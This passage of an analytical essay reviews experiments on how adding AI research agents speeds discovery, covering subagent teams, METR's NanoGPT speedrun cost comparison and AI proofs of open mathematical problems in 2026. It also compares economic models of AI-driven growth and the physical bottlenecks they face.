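The formula fits well overall, with an R² of 0.98, but the choice of a formula that can never exceed 100 guarantees diminishing returns. It predicts that eight subagents will lead four by 3.6 points after 72 hours, but the eight finished half a point behind. The statistical error is about as large as the predicted lead, so the experiment can't show whether the four extra subagents had added anything by then.

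Larger groups look far better in the same data if we measure how soon they reach a given score. One subagent needed 24 hours to reach 56.8. Four subagents needed three hours, so four times as many subagents made progress eight times as fast, which would be a λ of 1.5. But eight subagents took almost as long as four to reach the score that four had reached after 24 hours. λ was therefore above 1 between one and four subagents, and close to zero between four and eight.

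The formula also gives the best number of subagents for a given computing budget. This number grows with the square root of the budget, so doubling the budget raises it by a factor of about 1.4. The ideal is four subagents working for six hours each with 24 chip-hours, and 18 working for 32 hours each with 576 chip-hours, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested no more than eight.

### Dividing the work

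In both experiments every agent worked on the whole problem, but human organisations usually divide a problem into parts. Whether dividing it helps depends on the problem. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which agents can split up. On planning tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

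*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with a model trained to work in organisations. A "CEO" agent receives the task and can hire a limited number of specialists, all copies of the same model.

| Benchmark | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
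| Difficult software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

Larger organisations also do more computing in total. When Zarov and colleagues required a single agent to write as much as the eight-hire organisation before submitting an answer, the agent recovered about four-fifths of the organisation's advantage. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time.

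Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. This share grew more slowly than it would have if every agent had talked to every other, partly because the CEO agents learned to hire lead engineers whose work the others followed. The amount of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists produced about 1.3 times as much. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks and 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification, as one would expect if agents on fixed tasks run out of separate things to do. These exponents are probably too low, because the count of specialists leaves out the CEO. Zarov and colleagues calculate that output exactly proportional to the size of the whole organisation would give an exponent of about 0.73. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work.

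Agents can learn to work together better. The model trained in this kind of organisation did better with eight hires than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while two other models without that training each did worse on 12. Such training is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, so a measured λ applies only to one model in one kind of team at one time.

How a team communicates also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks tested, because workers had to wait for the manager and never heard from each other. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) also used a leader, but only to advise four agents that each worked on the whole problem. It compared this arrangement with independent work on programs for graphics chips. When the agents only shared findings,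 they produced faster programs than independent agents in five of seven cases and slower ones in two. When they also had different research roles, they produced the fastest program in all seven cases, improving on independent work by 2% to 28%. But Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### More agents or longer runs

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent that worked for a long time with four agents that worked separately and shared the same total budget equally. The four agents did better on average on three of the four tasks, by 21% on a programming contest, 14% on a simulated computer chip and 10% on an optimisation problem. They had no advantage at improving the training of a small language model. Because total spending was equal, the experiment tests how to divide a budget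 and does not show what four times as much research would achieve.

The single agent lost largely because it got stuck. As its record of past attempts grew, it reasoned less and made smaller changes. On the chip task, 532 of 763 turns by single agents produced no new solution to test. Tan and colleagues tried resetting stalled agents by deleting everything except the best solution. A stalled agent improved by 4.5% over its next 30 attempts after a reset, compared with 1.6% if it continued without one. Four communicating agents that reset three times did best on every task.

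Wang and colleagues saw the same problem on the network task, where an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. A pair of independent agents, given six hours each, reached 57.6.

The earlier comparison between more copies and faster thinking assumed that researchers keep making good use of extra thinking time. These agents did not, so adding a second copy helped more than doubling their time. But this seems to be because they handle long histories poorly, and a simple reset already fixes part of the problem.

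### What agents and people achieve for the same money

In July 2026, METR compared AI agents with human researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight graphics chips. By METR's count, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

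METR first estimated how much human work went into each 1% saved. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

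The effort needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. This implies a depletion exponent β close to zero, although METR doubts that it would stay near zero over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out much background work. One of the two contributors estimated general thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over a year, which would add substantially to METR's total of 1,650 hours for all contributors since the contest began.

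METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. An agent may achieve more than people on a small budget but less on a larger one. METR calls the budget at which they achieve the same amount the agent's "expenditure horizon". Anthropic's Opus 4.8 shortened training by about 1.5% and had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortened it by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. The two oldest models made no real progress.

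These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The accounting also favours people, because METR left out their small spending on computing but counted the agents' experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs.

Running many agents on small budgets may not overcome this limit, because copies with the same blind spots would mostly find the same improvements. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

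Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs on a related contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. Agents without internet access started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 closed 82%. None of them invented a fundamentally new method. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after one day and doubled that over the following week, so the best agents no longer stall within hours. Prime Intellect did not estimate the cost of human work, so these results don't give an expenditure horizon. But METR's figures of a few thousand dollars probably understate what newer models can do.

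### From scores to rates of discovery

None of these experiments measures λ as the idea production function defines it. They measure scores, and a team that scores 27% higher after 12 hours has not necessarily made progress 27% faster. Many of the scores also have a maximum, and near it even a brilliant new agent can add almost nothing. But some apparent limits come from the agents rather than the problem. On the chip program for attention, independent agents' scores levelled off just below 12, which looked like the limit of the problem until teams scored above 16.

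Putting a hundred agents on a single problem is also close to the worst case for duplicated work. In a whole field, most of them could work on other problems, so λ should be higher there. But every task in these experiments had automatic scoring. Wang and colleagues note that without it, choosing the best team's work would itself be a problem, and in most sciences experts need time to make that judgment.

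The runs also lasted only a few hours or days, so the agents had little time to use up the good ideas, build new instruments or open new lines of research, as scientists in a field do over years.

Companies already use far more agents than these experiments did. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. We can't estimate λ from a single success. OpenAI would have had to run smaller groups on the same problem to learn whether 1,000 agents would take ten times as long or hardly any longer.

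## Superintelligent research outside AI

Once AI can supply almost unlimited thinking, the pace of research will depend on whatever remains scarce. Drug companies will still need patients for trials, and particle physicists will still need accelerators. Economists disagree about how much these limits matter. In one model, economic growth hardly rises over the next fifty years, while in another it becomes infinite within six years.

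### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a long list of interdependent tasks. They assume that the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks is only 0.3, so scarce tasks become "weak links" that hold back everything else. Charles Jones illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he also points out that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Charles Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to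 test.

Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))**

The formula gives these increases in output.

| σ | Software fully automated (2% of the economy) | All cognitive work fully automated (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
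| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes that people whose work is automated stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, automating all cognitive work with infinitely good machines would raise output by 78% instead of 19% when σ is 0.3, which is still a modest gain.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation spreads as better technology makes machines cheaper and firms give them more tasks. The additional output pays for more research. In one version, machines get better at a given task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, the estimated gap for American business since 1950. Economic growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth.

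In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. But if people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve.

The estimates behind these scenarios are fragile. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap for American business would be 0.1 points instead of 3.6. In the slow scenario, growth would eventually explode if capital owners' long-run share of income were 38% instead of 36%, although it would still accelerate very gently at first.

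### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far faster progress. They apply the idea production function to the whole economy, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. With these values, technology improves by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its historical rate. To fit a century of such progress into a decade, research effort would have to rise about 620-fold in total. An immediate 22-fold jump would make progress ten times as fast, and growth of 40% a year over the decade would then maintain that pace as problems became harder.

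They think AI could supply much more than this. In 2025 they estimated that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, with better training contributing a factor of 10 and additional hardware a factor of 2.5. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing, and research effort grows only fivefold a year once AI contributes as much as all human researchers. At that rate, it would still grow about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than 300 years of progress, though solving the equation directly gives about 280.

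This result requires λ to stay at 0.75 while research effort grows ten-million-fold. Trammell calls that kind of extrapolation implausible in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. At his suggestion, MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a more pessimistic equation:

**growth rate of A = θ × ln(S)**

Here each tenfold increase in research effort adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that λ is 0.75 today. After a ten-million-fold increase in effort, λ falls to about 0.06 and technology grows by 19.6% a year, 13 times the normal rate of 1.5%.

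But technology reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the whole decade brings about 70 years of progress. The equation also leaves out depletion, and adding it back with a β of 2.4 reduces the total to about 35 years, which would still be 3.5 times as fast as normal. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is no longer clear under this equation.

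Research also needs equipment and physical work. In a version of the model that includes these, thinking has a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs have a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs stay fixed, making progress ten times as fast takes 80 times as much thinking, compared with 22 times in the version without physical inputs.

This version assumes a σ of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. With the same weights and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited thinking would make progress only about 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would also require at least 6.5 times as much equipment and physical work. Whether a century of progress could happen in a decade therefore depends on σ at least as much as on λ.

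MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance enormously even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. AI systems could also reanalyse old data and plan each experiment far more carefully. The argument about averages is weaker, because it assumes that rapid progress in one field can make up for stagnation in another. If people value better medicine and better software for different reasons, a thousandfold improvement in software would be a poor substitute for a cure for cancer.

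### Feedback between sectors

Davidson and colleagues ask whether progress in one sector can make up for diminishing returns in another. In their model, research and automation in each sector make research in other sectors more productive.

AI research in two fields can make progress accelerate even when neither field could sustain the acceleration alone. Suppose, for example, that the number of AI researchers depends on both software and chips, so that doubling the quality of either doubles the workforce. In each field, returns to research r are 0.6, below the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. If AI researchers work only on software, doubling their cumulative effort makes software 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as good, so the workforce grows only 1.5-fold, too little to keep progress accelerating. If they work on both, chips also become 1.5 times as good, and the workforce grows 2.3-fold.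 The combined returns are 1.2, which is above the threshold, so progress accelerates.

In the model, growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. One is feedback between sectors, and the other is economic, as higher output pays for more research. This is why the simulation described earlier reaches a singularity within six years even though AI automates only 5% of the work outside software research.

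In Jones and Tonetti's table, fully automating software adds at most a few percent to output. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' result because Jones and Tonetti's calculation treats software only as something the economy uses, while Davidson and colleagues also count how better software improves research, both in other fields and on software itself.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed many models of this kind and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

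### What separates the models

The models differ mainly in how fast AI takes over tasks and in how well it can make up for what remains scarce. They make similar assumptions about how quickly ideas become harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, which gives an r of 0.33, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's values give 0.31.

| | How fast AI takes over | Can abundant thinking make up for scarce inputs? | Result |
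|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | tasks left to people shrink by 1.7% or 4% a year at first | poorly (σ = 0.3) | 2.5% growth in 2075, or infinite incomes before 2060 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI research effort grows at least fivefold a year once it matches human effort | yes (σ = 1) | a century of progress in a decade, or more |
| Davidson and colleagues | all software research and 5% of other sectors | bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | singularity within six years |

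Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. But the speed of automation matters just as much, since growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines improve quickly enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because of earlier automation.

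Recent evidence from AI research points to much faster automation than either of Jones and Tonetti's versions. Tadepalli's estimates imply that the share of AI research tasks only people can do is shrinking by more than 90% a year. That figure comes from computer tasks, so it is a poor guide to automation in nursing or construction. Jones and Tonetti's figures cover the whole economy but come from a period when machines could not reason. Nobody yet has good measurements of how fast AI can take over laboratory work.

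### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics requires almost nothing but thinking. It needs no laboratory, and a proof checker such as Lean can easily verify every step of a formal proof. If abundant research by AI can speed up any science, it should speed up mathematics.

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI models could solve problems at about contest level, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. By May an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A few days later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems and wrote the proofs in Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. The Jacobian conjecture was settled in July, and *Mathematicians grapple with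 a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the reaction. In August OpenAI announced ten more results. One settled a problem about quantum games that Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student, as he describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026).

Some of the autumn results were more important still:

- In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is computationally intractable. Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).
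- On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson describes both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).
- On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

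This burst is strong evidence that more research effort can greatly speed up a field with no physical bottlenecks. Specialists had worked on some of these problems for decades, so those solutions were not easy discoveries that people had overlooked.

The burst is much weaker evidence about λ, because the AI models improved so much during the year. Suppose a company runs 100 times as many agents as before and solves problems ten times as fast. If the agents are no better, λ is 0.5. But if better agents alone would have made progress five times as fast, running more of them only doubled the speed, and λ is 0.15. To estimate λ, we would need to know how many agents ran and which problems they solved and failed to solve.

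*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The paper is about AI research, but it suggests a similar explanation for mathematics. When a new AI model can solve problems that its predecessors could not, it may quickly clear a backlog that built up over decades. Progress would then slow until a better model arrived. Running more copies of the model would clear the backlog sooner but would not make it larger. Tracking how many problems one model solves each month, with a fixed number of copies, would test this explanation.

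The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are also an example of duplicated work. The second company's effort confirmed the theorem and may have produced useful new methods, but it did not solve another famous problem. We can't tell from one case how common such duplication is. It may be most common for famous problems, because every company wants to solve them.

### From proofs to open-ended research

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that mathematics could be a misleading guide to other work. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

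Verification helps AI in at least two ways. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can score each answer. A company can also run thousands of agents on a theorem and keep the one correct proof, but if the agents produced a thousand plausible theories of ageing, biologists would still have to test them.

But finding an answer can take new ideas even when the answer can be verified. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI systems that can invent such constructions may also come up with good hypotheses in biology, even if it takes much longer to find out which are right.

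### Trials, instruments and factories

Structural biology shows that one step of a project can become much faster without doing much to speed up the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, did in a year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years. But finding a protein's structure is only an early step towards making a drug. As Benjamin Jones explains, researchers also have to learn how chemical changes to the protein affect what it does in a cell. They then have to find a compound that is potent enough and has few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

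Benjamin Jones cites Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers also transformed some key tasks in particle physics, while people still do a large share of the important ones.

How much trials slow down medicine depends on whether each one has to wait for the last. Suppose a drug takes four years of research and six years of trials. If AI made the research instantaneous, a drug would still take six years, so development would be 1.7 times as fast. But the number of new drugs per year could rise much more. If the share of drugs that succeed in trials rose from a tenth to half, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs, starting six years later.

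MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that fixed delays would postpone a period of rapid progress without preventing it. Their argument holds when companies can test many ideas at once. If researchers need the results of one trial to design the next drug, three generations of drugs take at least 18 years, however many trials run in parallel.

Simulations could replace some experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to help in fields such as materials science and drug research. Simulations are most useful where scientists already know the underlying laws. They can't reveal a drug's side effect if it depends on something nobody knows about the body, and finding such side effects is one of the main reasons for running trials.

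Shortages of equipment may be more temporary, because AI and robots could build more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an automated factory that can build a copy of itself in two years. If three-quarters of such factories do so and the rest make other goods, their number doubles about every 2.5 years. They also consider a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. With running costs of $25,000 a year, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

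The robot calculation assumes that wages stay constant as the number of robots grows. In practice, adding robots would make their work cheaper, so each additional robot would earn less. The factories also need land, permits and raw materials, and robots must first become as skilled as the workers they replace.

If factories did double every 2.5 years and research equipment grew at the same rate, the 6.5-fold increase needed for a tenfold speed-up would take almost seven years. That would remove one major limit on physics and engineering. It would help medicine less, because more equipment cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.
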